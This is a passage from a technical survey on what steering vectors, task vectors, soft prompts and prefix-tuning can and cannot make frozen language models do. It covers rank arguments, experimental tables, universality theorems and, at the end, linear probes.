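so c² = 1, and y is either x or −x. A rank-one matrix can do both of these, with W = xxᵀ/(x·x) for copying and the negative of that matrix for negation. It cannot do any other two-way task.

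### The test on two-way tasks

Dong and colleagues used ten examples per prompt and measured accuracy in each direction and in both at once. Each pair of numbers below gives the accuracy with examples, then the accuracy with a task vector.

| Task | Forward | Backward | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small letter and capital | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
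| English and Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
| English and Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Present and past tense | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 / 0.73 |

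The letter task is the clearest case. The model does it perfectly when given examples, but with the vector it usually produces the right letter and gets the case wrong about half of the time.

The translation rows are weaker evidence because, even with ten examples in the prompt, Llama 7B translates correctly in both directions only 54–70% of the time. Part of the vector's low score therefore comes from the difficulty of the task itself. Dividing the vector's accuracy by the accuracy with examples allows for this, and the vector still loses more on two-way tasks. Across the eight tasks other than copying and antonyms (the table omits one, the past participle), it kept 51–67% of the accuracy with examples on both directions at once, compared with 69–101% on single directions.

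Copying and antonyms are the two exceptions, and Dong and colleagues match copying to y = x and antonyms to y = −x, the two cases in the proof. Any theory can explain copying, since both directions follow the same rule. The match for antonyms is doubtful because it requires the model to represent "sad" as roughly the negative of "happy", but words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts, and language models tend to represent them as similar. A simpler explanation is that "give the opposite" is one familiar rule that works in both directions, whereas translating in both directions takes two rules and a check of which language the input is in.

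If a single blended example is the problem, several should help. Dong and colleagues tried this with Llama 13B by inserting a different task vector at every arrow in a prompt that also contained a few ordinary examples. On two-way tasks, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Examples in prompt | No vector | One vector | A vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 50.7 | – |
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
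| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

The extra vectors added only one or two points, whereas combining a single vector with one ordinary example had added almost ten. This doesn't test the rank argument very well, because the ordinary examples already remove the rank limit of one. A cleaner test would use several vectors and no ordinary examples.

### What does the theorem explain?

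Taken literally, the theorem rules out results that a real vector achieves. A model chooses its answer by giving every token a score that depends linearly on the final activation. If all predictions were multiples of one vector, every positive multiple would give the same token the highest score, and every negative multiple would do so for another token, so the model could give at most two different answers. On the task of turning 26 small letters into capitals, it would be right at most 2 times out of 26, or about 8% of the time, whereas the real vector scored 91%.

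Llama therefore doesn't apply a rank-one map to the letters. The pretrained network already contains the pairing of small letters with capitals, and the vector selects that pairing, much as Todd and colleagues' vectors trigger a procedure. An explanation of why vectors fail on two-way tasks must then explain why they fail to select the swap.

One possible reason, which doesn't depend on the matrix, is that a task vector acts like a single example. Someone who saw only "a → A" would not know whether "B" should become "b" or stay as it is. A blend of examples from both directions might be just as ambiguous. However, a task vector seems to convey more than a single ordinary example does. In Llama 13B, a vector with no examples scored 85% on grammatical tasks such as plurals, while one example with no vector scored 56%. On translation, the scores were 74% and 58%. This may be because a blend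 of ten examples is more typical of the task than any one of them.

Another possible reason is that the vector acts as a simple shift, y = x + v. If every capital differs from its small letter by the same v, one vector can convert all 26 letters in one direction. Converting them back requires −v, so one vector can do both only if v = −v, which means v = 0. This account explains the one-way successes, the two-way failures and the success with copying, but not the success with antonyms.

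Both accounts assume that the later layers use the vector the same way for every input. Those layers are nonlinear, so in principle they could respond to one vector differently for small letters and capitals. Dong and colleagues also tested only vectors extracted from prompts. A vector trained directly on the swap might do better, just as trained vectors stored far more text than anyone had found in a vector extracted from an ordinary prompt. Their theorem is proved for a simplified layer, not for Llama, but it was a good guide to where extracted vectors would fail in Llama.

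The ICLR 2026 version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* calls the blended examples "representative demonstrations" instead of linear combinations. Its abstract still predicts that task vectors fail on high-rank mappings and does not address the 26 letters. Dong and colleagues had already written in 2025 that the conjecture might not fully describe in-context learning.

### Rules that no single example shows

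Some rules can only be worked out by comparing several examples. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models strings of one to ten random characters, where the answer was 0 for strings shorter than six characters and 1 otherwise. A single example isn't enough to locate the cutoff. They also used familiar tasks such as naming a country's capital.

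A single task vector, averaged over many prompts, made the model as accurate on capitals as the examples did. On the length rule, the same method left accuracy near 50%, which is chance. In many of the failures, the model did not answer with 0 or 1, so the vector had conveyed neither the possible answers nor the rule for choosing between them.

Zheng and colleagues then copied one vector from each example's answer position and inserted these vectors at the matching positions of another prompt, which had different examples and random answers. This restored performance on the length rule, and it worked better the more vectors they copied. The information from the separate examples seemed to merge into one vector in later layers for capitals, but to stay spread out for the length rule.

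A lack of space can't explain this. For strings of one to ten characters, there are 18 possible rules, with nine places to put the border and two ways to assign the answers, so specifying one takes only about 4.2 bits. The model doesn't seem to collect that information at the position from which researchers usually copy the vector. It doesn't have to during normal in-context learning, because it can attend to all the examples when it answers.

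### Tasks with several parts

Early experiments on task vectors used at most a few dozen tasks, mostly with one-word answers. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, built a set of 3,096 tasks from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with sample answers. Their tasks include rewriting sentences, classifying topics and generating text. For each task, they extracted a vector from a prompt with seven examples, inserted it into layer 15 of Llama 3 8B, and had another language model grade the output from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness.

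The vectors worked well on only a small share of the tasks. With a vector, the model translated a sentence about a novel into French, classified "World Cup football results" as sports, and turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water". But when it was supposed to label a banana, a pen and a shark by type, it listed the three words in different orders, and when it was supposed to label the parts of speech in a sentence, it repeated the sentence. With examples in the prompt, it did both labeling tasks correctly.

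Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the model may represent that it has to pick a category, but not what the categories stand for.

The researchers suspected that many of the failed tasks consist of several smaller ones, so they tested a task with clear parts. The model had to read a description of a car and write a short record with fields for colour, city and model. In one condition, the researchers inserted a single task vector at the arrow, before the record began. In the other, they inserted a new vector at each step, taken from the corresponding place in an example's record. The colour vector, for instance, might come from a green car's record when the new car was red. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

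| Next token | No vector | One vector | A vector for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector made almost no difference to any of these tokens. The vectors for each step conveyed something like "now give the colour", and the model took the colour itself from the description.

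The comparison favours the separate vectors, though, because each acted immediately before the measured token, while the single vector acted once, several tokens earlier. Researchers usually add a steering vector at every position, which Tikhonov and colleagues did not test here. They also used only one model, with other language models as graders. The experiment does show that the activation at the arrow doesn't contain a usable plan for the whole record.

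### Examples also turn things down

These experiments all insert vectors copied from other prompts and measure how well the model then performs. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) instead works out exactly what the examples in a prompt do to each attention head.

An attention head gives each earlier position i a score sᵢ and turns the scores into weights e^(sᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(sᵢ) over all positions. Its output u is the weighted sum of a vector vᵢ from each position. We can split Z into a part from the examples and a part Z′ from everything else, and call the output that the head would give if it could not see the examples u′. In u′, the other positions have weights e^(sᵢ)/Z′. In u, they have weights e^(sᵢ)/Z, which are smaller by the factor w = Z′/Z. If b is what the examples contribute to the weighted sum, then

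u = w × u′ + b

The number w is the share of attention that the examples leave for the rest of the prompt. So the examples add something new to a head's output and also scale down what was there before.

Suppose the examples take three quarters of a head's attention, so w = ¼, and contribute b = (0, 3). The table shows the added vector required for each of two inputs.

| Output without examples, u′ | Output with examples, u | Vector that would have to be added, u − u′ |
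|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (1, 3) | (−3, 3) |
| (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |

Both rows have the same w and b, yet they need different added vectors. In general, the required vector is b − (1 − w)u′, which depends on the input through u′. A fixed vector can supply the shift b and correct for the average effect of the scaling, but it cannot scale each input's own content.

The equation is exact only if one computes w and b separately for each input. Xiong and colleagues averaged them over 32 queries to get a reusable "task operator", which they apply when the model runs without examples. The averaging is reasonable because w and b varied little between queries. Across four models and three tasks, the standard deviation of w was below 10% of its mean in 81% of cases, where each case is one head at one layer and position. In 92% of cases, the average cosine similarity between the b vectors for different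 queries was above 0.9.

They compared the operator with several kinds of fixed vector, using eight examples for each method. These are the accuracies in per cent for Qwen3 8B:

| Task | No examples | Task vector (Hendel and colleagues' method) | Function vector (Todd and colleagues' method) | Task operator | Examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0 | 49 | 37 | 67 | 69 |
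| Plurals | 0 | 65 | 54 | 75 | 83 |
| Capitalise a list of letters | 0 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a list | 0 | 9 | 21 | 60 | 67 |
| Remove repeated letters | 0 | 9 | 57 | 66 | 77 |
| GSM8K | 59 | 74 | 64 | 79 | 91 |
| MATH-500 | 19 | 26 | 22 | 51 | 61 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 21 | 23 | 20 | 33 | 35 |

GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices.

Fixed vectors could capitalise a list, which means doing the same thing to each letter, but they mostly failed to reverse one, which means looking up a different position at every step. The lists had 5 to 12 letters in both tasks, so the length of the answer doesn't explain the difference. Removing repeated letters also depends on the rest of the list, yet one kind of fixed vector scored 57% on it with one model. On Llama 3.1 8B, both kinds scored 2% on the same task, and the operator scored 28%.

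Some of the gains in mathematics probably come from putting the answer in the expected format. The researchers counted only answers that followed the words "The answer is". Without examples, Qwen3 8B scored 59% on GSM8K and the smaller Qwen3 4B scored 75%, though the larger model is unlikely to be worse at arithmetic. On Llama 3.1 8B, examples barely helped with MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, and the operator did not help either.

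The operator is also much bigger than a single vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 numbers for the shifts and 32 for the scales in each of 32 layers. That makes 132,096 numbers per token position, and the operator covers several positions. Many of these numbers are unnecessary, since keeping the most important fifth of the layer-position combinations preserved nearly all of the accuracy on capitalising and reversing, although keeping only 1% preserved almost none of it.

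To test whether the scaling matters, Xiong and colleagues removed parts of the operator in Qwen3 4B. In some of these tests, they changed only the template, the tokens that are the same in every prompt, such as "Input:" and "Output:".

| What they applied | English to French | Capitalise | Reverse | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 24 |
| Scale and shift, all positions | 67 | 100 | 39 | 86 | 51 |
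| Scale and shift, template only | 67 | 100 | 8 | 80 | 47 |
| Scale only, template only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 31 |
| Shift only, template only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 10 |

The shift alone scored zero on translation and made the model much worse at mathematics, even after the researchers refitted it to work without the scaling. They conclude that the shift and the scaling work only together. Still, an added vector can work without scaling, since a function vector, which is just an added vector, scored 95% on capitalising with the same model. Shifting every head in every layer without scaling anything down probably pushes the activations far outside their usual range, and adding one vector in one layer does less damage.

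For reversing a list, position mattered more than scaling. Accuracy was 8% when the researchers applied both a scale and a shift only at the template positions, and 39% when they also applied them at the positions of the list and the answer. A task vector at one position is therefore at a disadvantage on such a task, both because it can't scale the existing activation and because it acts in only one of the places where the examples have an effect.

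### Offsets that depend on the activation

A natural next step is to let the offset vary with the activation h that it modifies. The simplest version has a fixed direction a and a strength that depends linearly on h:

h → h + a(c·h)

Here c is a second vector, which determines what the strength responds to. This takes 2d numbers instead of d.

An offset that depends on the activation can swap the case of letters, at least in a simple model. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is +1 for small letters and −1 for capitals, and the other coordinates encode which letter it is. A fixed offset of −2 on the first coordinate turns "a" into "A", but it moves "A" to −3, which represents neither case. An offset of −2 times the coordinate swaps +1 and −1, so it works in both directions for all 26 letters.

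This doesn't contradict the theorem about rank-one maps, because the residual stream keeps the original activation and the offset only adds to it. The complete map is then the identity plus a rank-one matrix, and such a map can swap any two vectors x and y of equal length. With c = x − y, the map

h → h − 2c(c·h)/(c·c)

sends x to y and y to x. So a rank of one is not an obstacle in itself. The theorem depends on the prediction containing nothing of the input except its dot product with the blended example.

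Kwon and colleagues use a larger version of the same idea. For a set of unlabelled queries, they record the activation at the end of the last layer with and without examples in the prompt. They then use ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large entries) to fit a matrix that predicts the difference from the activation without examples. The matrix then gives the offset for each new query. On eight classification benchmarks and five models, this raised average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier task vectors. Making the offset depend on the input may not account for all of the gain, because the earlier methods fit their vectors less directly to the effect of the examples. The matrix is also much larger than a single vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million, compared with 4,096 for a vector.

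Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. They trained an offset for each layer, either a fixed vector or a rank-r matrix times the activation, and compared both kinds with full fine-tuning on six benchmarks covering common sense, mathematics and long nested list operations. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, each method fell short of full fine-tuning.

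| Model | Fixed vectors | Rank 1 | Rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

Fixed vectors came within five points on average, and within two on Llama 3.1 8B. A constant shift in each layer therefore seems to be enough for most of what these benchmarks require. The gap was much larger on nested list operations, where Qwen3 4B scored 65.3% with fixed vectors, 63.6% with rank 1, 74.0% with rank 8 and 77.1% with full fine-tuning. Like reversing a list, that benchmark depends heavily on how the parts of a long input relate to one another.

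It makes sense that these offsets come close to fine-tuning, because changing a weight matrix from W to W + ΔW changes its output by ΔW × h, an offset that depends linearly on the activation h. Adila and colleagues work out when an offset can replace a weight change, and warn that the equivalence holds only for small changes.

*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* compares fixed vectors with offsets that depend linearly on the activation, using an artificial classification problem. The linear offsets did better when the required change was complex, but they needed more data than fixed vectors when it was simple. They also take more space. In a model with a width of 4,096, a rank-8 offset has 65,536 numbers per layer, 16 times as many as a fixed vector.

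Making the offset nonlinear seems to add little. When Adila and colleagues put a nonlinear function between the two factors of their low-rank matrix, accuracy on a common-sense benchmark hardly changed in Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters or more. This may be because the rest of the network is already nonlinear.

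## Can the rest of the network make up for a simple offset?

A fixed offset is the same for every input, but its effect can vary because the layers that process it are nonlinear. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect depends on the activation that receives the vector and on the computation that follows. A network with two hidden units is enough to show this.

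### Switching functions with a constant

Take an input x between −1 and 1 and the network

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1 + v₁)

h₂ = ReLU(−x + 1 + v₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ − 1

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. We can't touch the weights and can only choose the offset (v₁, v₂).

| Offset | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x + 1 | 1 − x | 1 |
| (0, −2) | x + 1 | 0 | x |
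| (−2, 0) | 0 | 1 − x | −x |
| (−1, −1) | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | x − 1 if x is positive, −x − 1 if x is negative |

With the offset (0, −2), the second unit receives −x − 1, which is never positive, so the unit is off for every input and the network outputs x. With the offset (−2, 0), the first unit is off instead and the network outputs −x. Adding a constant before the nonlinearity can therefore change the output from x to −x, which adding a constant to the output could never do.

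The weights could already produce both functions, and the offset only determined which one the network computed. Computing 2x would require different weights, because the slope of this network's output is always −1, 0 or 1, whatever the offset. So would computing 1 − |x|, because a sum of two ReLU curves never bends downwards.

The last offset in the table is the average of the two that work. With it, the network computes |x| − 1, which is neither task nor their average, since x and −x average to zero everywhere. At x = 0, both tasks give 0, but the averaged offset gives −1. Averaging is harmless when both offsets turn off the same units. For example, (0, −2) and (0, −4) both copy x, and so does their average, (0, −3). This may be why researchers can average activations over many prompts for one task, while an average over two tasks, as with the two coins, may fit neither.

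In a transformer, an offset v in the residual stream reaches the next perceptron's hidden units through a weight matrix W. If we ignore the normalisation that usually comes first, units that used to receive Wh + b now receive Wh + (b + Wv). So the offset changes the units' *biases*, the constants that a network adds before its nonlinearity.

### What biases alone can do

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, asked how many functions a network can compute if only its biases can change. Their network has one hidden layer of n units:

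y = A₁φ(B₁x + b₁) + … + Aₙφ(Bₙx + bₙ)

They draw the weights A and B at random from the range −R to R and freeze them. They prove that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs and any error tolerance, if n is large enough, it is almost certain that some choice of biases brings the network within that tolerance of the function on the whole set.

The theorem requires the nonlinearity φ to be continuous and exactly zero below some threshold. It also requires that networks using φ can approximate any continuous function with all weights and biases within a range smaller than R. ReLU meets these conditions. The theorem as stated does not cover the smooth nonlinearities used in many current language models, which only approach zero.

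The proof uses much the same idea as the toy network. A small network with trained weights can approximate the function. In a huge random layer, some units will happen to have nearly the same weights as the units of that small network. The biases turn off all the others.

Finding these units by luck takes an enormous layer. Suppose each weight must fall within a given 1% of its range. With one input and one output, a unit has two weights, and about one random unit in 10,000 will match a given target. With the 784 pixels of a small image as inputs and ten outputs, a unit has 794 weights, and the chance is one in 10¹⁵⁸⁸. Williams and colleagues stress that the proof shows only that some width is enough, and that it overestimates the necessary width by orders of magnitude.

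In practice, far fewer units were enough. They used the same layer of 32,000 random units for seven image-classification tasks, keeping the weights fixed and training new biases for each task. Accuracy was similar to that of a fully trained network of the same size, which has about 25 million parameters, on every task except one with handwritten Japanese characters. In another test, with 10,000 units and handwritten digits, they trained only an on-off switch for each unit. This scored 91.9%, compared with 93.4% for biases, so most of the benefit of training biases came from choosing which units to use.

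The theorem does not show that one offset can make a given language model compute anything, because it lets us choose the width after we know the function, and the model's width is fixed. The theorem also gives each hidden unit its own bias. In the smallest GPT-2, each perceptron has 3,072 hidden units but an offset has only 768 numbers, so the possible bias changes Wv span at most 768 dimensions, and turning off one unit will usually disturb others. The 32,000 biases for one image task also take 512,000 bits at 16 bits each, almost eight times what a vector in Llama 3.1 8B can hold.

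A language model has many layers and trained weights, which contain far more useful functions than random weights. How much a bias can achieve depends heavily on the weights. Williams and colleagues also trained biases in recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in at each step, to produce a repeating wave. This worked when the random recurrent weights were large enough. When they were smaller, the network produced the first peak and then went flat. Networks with trained weights did not have this problem.

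### One vector at the input

Researchers have studied the same question for prompts. A soft prompt, called a soft prefix in the coin experiments, enters only at the input. *Prefix-tuning* supplies trained vectors to every attention layer, so a prefix of length one in a 32-layer model consists of 32 vectors.

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) constructs a transformer in which one input vector can specify any map from a single input token to a single output token. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the transformer has width V, and the vector serves as a lookup table. With three tokens, the map 1 → 2, 2 → 3, 3 → 1 becomes the vector (2/3, 3/3, 1/3). If the input is token 2, the network reads the second entry, 3/3, and outputs token 3. An ordinary token in place of the vector could select only 3 of the 27 possible maps.

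With a vocabulary of 52 letters, such a vector could specify the swap between lowercase and uppercase letters that extracted vectors failed to produce in Llama. But Llama's width is much smaller than its vocabulary. Specifying an arbitrary map on the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3.1 would take about 2.2 million bits, or 33 times the most one vector can hold.

In a given attention layer, a prefix can do much less. Suppose a position gives three earlier tokens 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention. If a prefix vector takes half of the attention, the shares become 30%, 15% and 5%, in the same ratio as before. With a share a for the prefix vector s, an original output t and the layer's value matrix W_V, the new output is

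t′ = a × W_V s + (1 − a) × t

Xiong and colleagues use this equation for worked examples. Here it applies to one trained vector, so the prefix pushes the output in the same direction for every input. With n prefix vectors, the push can vary within at most n dimensions.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers that they had trained on number sequences:

| Tasks in training | Task for the prefix | Prefix length | Accuracy |
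|---|---|---|---|
| Sort upwards | Sort downwards | 1 | 0% |
| Sort upwards, sort downwards, add 1, add 2 | Sort upwards | 1 | 95% |
| Same four | Sort downwards | 1 | 90% |
| Same four | Sort upwards, then add 1 | 12 | 93% |
| Same four | Replace each number by how often it occurs | 12 | 1% |

The model trained only to sort in ascending order attends to the smallest numbers first, and the prefix could not reverse this. Full fine-tuning reached 85% on sorting in descending order. A prefix could select a trained task or combine two of them, but it could not teach the model to count. A LoRA update with as many parameters as the 12-vector prefix reached 92% on counting, so the prefix did not fail because it had too few parameters.

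These limits change once there are more layers. An offset v in the residual stream enters the next attention layer at every position where someone adds it. Without normalisation and position encoding, the score that position i gives to position j becomes

(xᵢ + v)ᵀH(xⱼ + v) = xᵢᵀHxⱼ + xᵢᵀHv + vᵀHxⱼ + vᵀHv

where H combines the layer's query and key matrices. The second and fourth terms are the same for all j, so they have no effect on how position i divides its attention. The third can make some tokens more attractive, but by the same amount for every position that looks at them. Petrov and colleagues find terms of the same kind when they follow a prefix's effect into the next layer. So an offset can redirect attention, which a prefix can't do within its own layer, but it cannot change H, which determines what kind of token looks for what other kind.

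In deep models, these indirect effects add up. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found that prefixes considerably change the attention patterns of large language models, though the models still do worse than with LoRA. They attribute this to the prefix and the input competing for attention, so that a long prefix takes attention away from the input and a short one gets little when the input is long. An added offset takes no share of attention directly, so it should have less of this problem.

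### Networks built to obey a prompt

Several theorems show that prompts can make a frozen transformer compute almost anything, but most apply to a transformer whose weights were designed for the proof. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that with suitable weights, a single attention head with a prefix can approximate any continuous function. Their construction for sequence-to-sequence functions needs a number of layers proportional to the sequence length. These results don't conflict with the limits they found earlier, because the designed network never has to change what it attends to. Better approximations need longer prefixes, so the theorem doesn't show that one vector is enough.

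In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) round all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. They give each function its own prompt and build a transformer that uses the prompt to look up the function. If the input and the output are single numbers with ten levels each, there are 10¹⁰ functions, and a ten-digit prompt is enough to identify one. With sequences of two tokens and two numbers per token, there are 10,000 possible inputs and as many outputs, which gives 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ functions. Identifying one then takes about 133,000 bits, about twice what a vector in Llama 3.1 8B can hold.

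*Ask, and it shall be given* goes further and proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt serves as a computer program, and a complicated function may need a long one. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves universality for a transformer with only one layer and one head, though with an exponential number of prompt vectors.

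Two papers from 2026 avoid designing the weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, take a single attention layer with random weights and prove that a soft prompt can almost surely make it approximate any function of a broad class (Hölder functions, which don't change too abruptly). Each prompt vector stores one known point xᵢ of the function and its value yᵢ. Hsu and Lai solve linear equations for the vectors so that attention to each one depends on how close the query x is to xᵢ. The output is approximately

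(w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²)

and h sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. With a thousand vectors, the layer can trace a curve in detail. With one vector, the formula reduces to y₁ and the output is the same for every input. For functions of one variable with limited slope, the error bound falls roughly as n to the power −2/3, so a thousand times as many vectors make it about a hundred times smaller.

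In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) prove that transformers with random weights can almost surely simulate every transformer in a given class if the embedding is wide enough. They choose the input embedding to encode a description of the target model, which is again much more than one vector.

### Two examples that no prompt fits

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also proved that if a given transformer layer's weights meet some conditions, there are two examples that no prompt, however long, can make the layer reproduce. The two inputs end in the same token x₀ but begin with different tokens.

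x₀ attends to the prompt in the same way in both examples, so it receives the same vector p from the prompt each time. Suppose it receives (1, 0, 0, 0) from the rest of the first input and (0, 1, 0, 0) from the rest of the second. The layer's attention output is a weighted average of p and one of these. Suppose also that the right answers require outputs of (0, 0, 1, 0) in the first example and (0, 0, 0, 1) in the second. The first output is possible only if the third number of p is positive and the fourth is zero, while the second is possible only if the third is zero and the fourth is positive. Extra prompt vectors only change p, so they can't make both outputs possible.

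A fixed offset at the same place fails too, because the two examples need different offsets, (−1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 1). In tests with vectors of ten numbers, adding more prompt vectors stopped reducing the error after a certain point, while a small LoRA update fitted both examples almost perfectly.

The theorem covers one layer, and further layers could correct the result. For deeper transformers, Wang and colleagues prove only that different inputs cannot give the same output if no layer is too sensitive to changes in its input. Whether a layer meets this condition depends partly on the size of the prompt vectors, which grew during training in LLaMA 7B.

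### A count that applies to every transformer

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, derived a limit for an arbitrary transformer, whether random, designed or trained. Suppose we want chosen outputs for k inputs of m tokens each, using p prompt vectors. Let d be the width, r the greatest length of a vector and ε the error we accept. L measures sensitivity, so that a change in the prompt moves the output at most L times as far. The share of all possible sets of outputs that some prompt can produce is then at most

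[(3Lr/ε)ᵖ / (r/3ε)ᵐᵏ]ᵈ

The numerator counts prompts with distinguishable effects, and the denominator counts distinguishable outputs. For example, let p = 1, m = 1, r = 30, ε = 1 and L = 1,000. The fraction in brackets is then 90,000/10ᵏ, which is below 1 for five or more inputs. At a width of 4,096, the reachable share for five inputs is 0.9⁴⁰⁹⁶, or less than 10⁻¹⁸⁷. Raising L to 10²⁰ only raises the limit from five inputs to 22.

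These outputs are whole activations with 4,096 numbers each. Choosing a token takes about 17 bits, so by the same count one vector could still determine the answers for roughly 4,000 inputs. The argument is essentially the earlier one about distinguishable offsets, with a step size s of about ε/L. It also applies to an offset in a middle layer if L describes only the layers after that offset.

Even if a vector can reach only a tiny share of the possible sets of outputs, that share may include the ones users want. Most possible sets are random tables, and the few that users want may be much easier to reach because the model learned similar tasks in training.

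Meyer and colleagues also prove that a given transformer can memorise only a limited number of input-output pairs from its prompt, however long the prompt is. So adding vectors at the input can't compensate indefinitely for weights that don't suit the task. They also estimate that one network designed in the universality literature would need a prompt with more than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ numbers to memorise two pairs of two-token sequences.

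### Ordinary text

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, analysed prompts made of ordinary tokens. If the possible answers have a limited length, someone who knows the queries in advance can build a transformer that a prompt can steer to any of those answers. Without that limit, this is impossible for some sets of queries. Whatever the transformer's weights, prompts whose length grows only as a power of the answers' length can't produce some sets of answers.

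For any given transformer, a prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on average, because its influence fades as the answer gets longer. If the prompt is far too long, the query has little influence, so the model gives nearly the same answer to different queries of equal length that end in the same token. In at least some transformers, a prompt whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems. Even when a good prompt exists, finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

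An offset added at a single position probably fades in the same way, which fits the car-record experiment, where one vector hardly affected the later fields. An offset added at every position is as strong at the thousandth token as at the first, so the argument about short prompts doesn't apply to it.

Offsets also put a model into states that text does not. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for weights and steering vectors drawn from continuous distributions, the probability that a steered activation exactly equals the activation from some text prompt is zero. A proof about all text prompts therefore doesn't directly apply to all offsets. The steered activation could still be very close to one produced by text, so the result doesn't show that steering achieves anything text can't.

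### What a limit is a limit of

The number of bits a vector can hold is the only limit that applies to every model of a given width and precision. For tasks within that limit, a claim such as "no single vector can do this task" is incomplete without the frozen model, the layer and the positions it applies to. For example, the rank-one result applies to a particular simplified layer, while Petrov and colleagues' lookup transformer can perform the same two-way mappings from one vector.

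Even within one model, an offset's effect depends on the layer where it is added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation h by a matrix U to get a score for each token. If we ignore the final normalisation, adding an offset v there changes the scores from Uh to Uh + Uv, so each token's score shifts by a fixed amount regardless of the input. That fits the trained reasoning vector that mostly made "To" a more likely first word. The same offset added a few layers earlier could turn hidden units on and off, as in the toy network.

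Adding a fixed vector to a perceptron's output has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream just afterwards, since the sum is the same. But Adila and colleagues show that the choice matters once the offset depends on the activation. An offset computed only from the perceptron's output can't depend on information which that output has lost. If the perceptron gives the same output for every input, the offset is constant, whereas one computed from the full residual stream can still vary.

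When a steering vector fails, the failure is evidence only about the place where it was added in that one model. If vectors trained directly at several layers and positions also fail, that is stronger evidence that a single vector can't carry the task. If a LoRA update with the same number of parameters then succeeds, the problem is probably where the parameters act rather than how many there are.

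## How many objectives can be read from one vector at once?

A developer might want one vector to make a model honest, concise and polite. The later layers then have to tell the three objectives apart from the same d numbers, and so does a researcher checking which objectives the vector contains. The simplest way to read a property from a vector is to take a weighted sum of its numbers.

### What a probe shows

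A linear probe computes w·h + b from an activation h and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. Training sets the weights w and the constant b using labelled examples. Suppose a researcher records activations for 1,000 flattering replies and 1,000 plain ones, trains a probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe is right 95% of the time in the test, the activations contain something that distinguishes the two sets and a weighted sum is enough to extract it, but it could be the length of the replies rather than flattery.

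High accuracy on the training examples shows almost nothing. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many ways a flat surface through the origin can divide N points in d dimensions into "yes" and "no". As long as the points are not specially aligned, the number is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings. In any number of dimensions, 2d points give exactly half.

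At a width of 4,096, a probe has a 50% chance of perfectly fitting coin-flip labels on 8,192 activations. The chance falls quickly around that point, from about 98% at 8,000 activations to about 1% at 8,400. With fewer than 4,096 activations, a probe can fit any labels, so it would separate the 2,000 replies perfectly even with shuffled labels.

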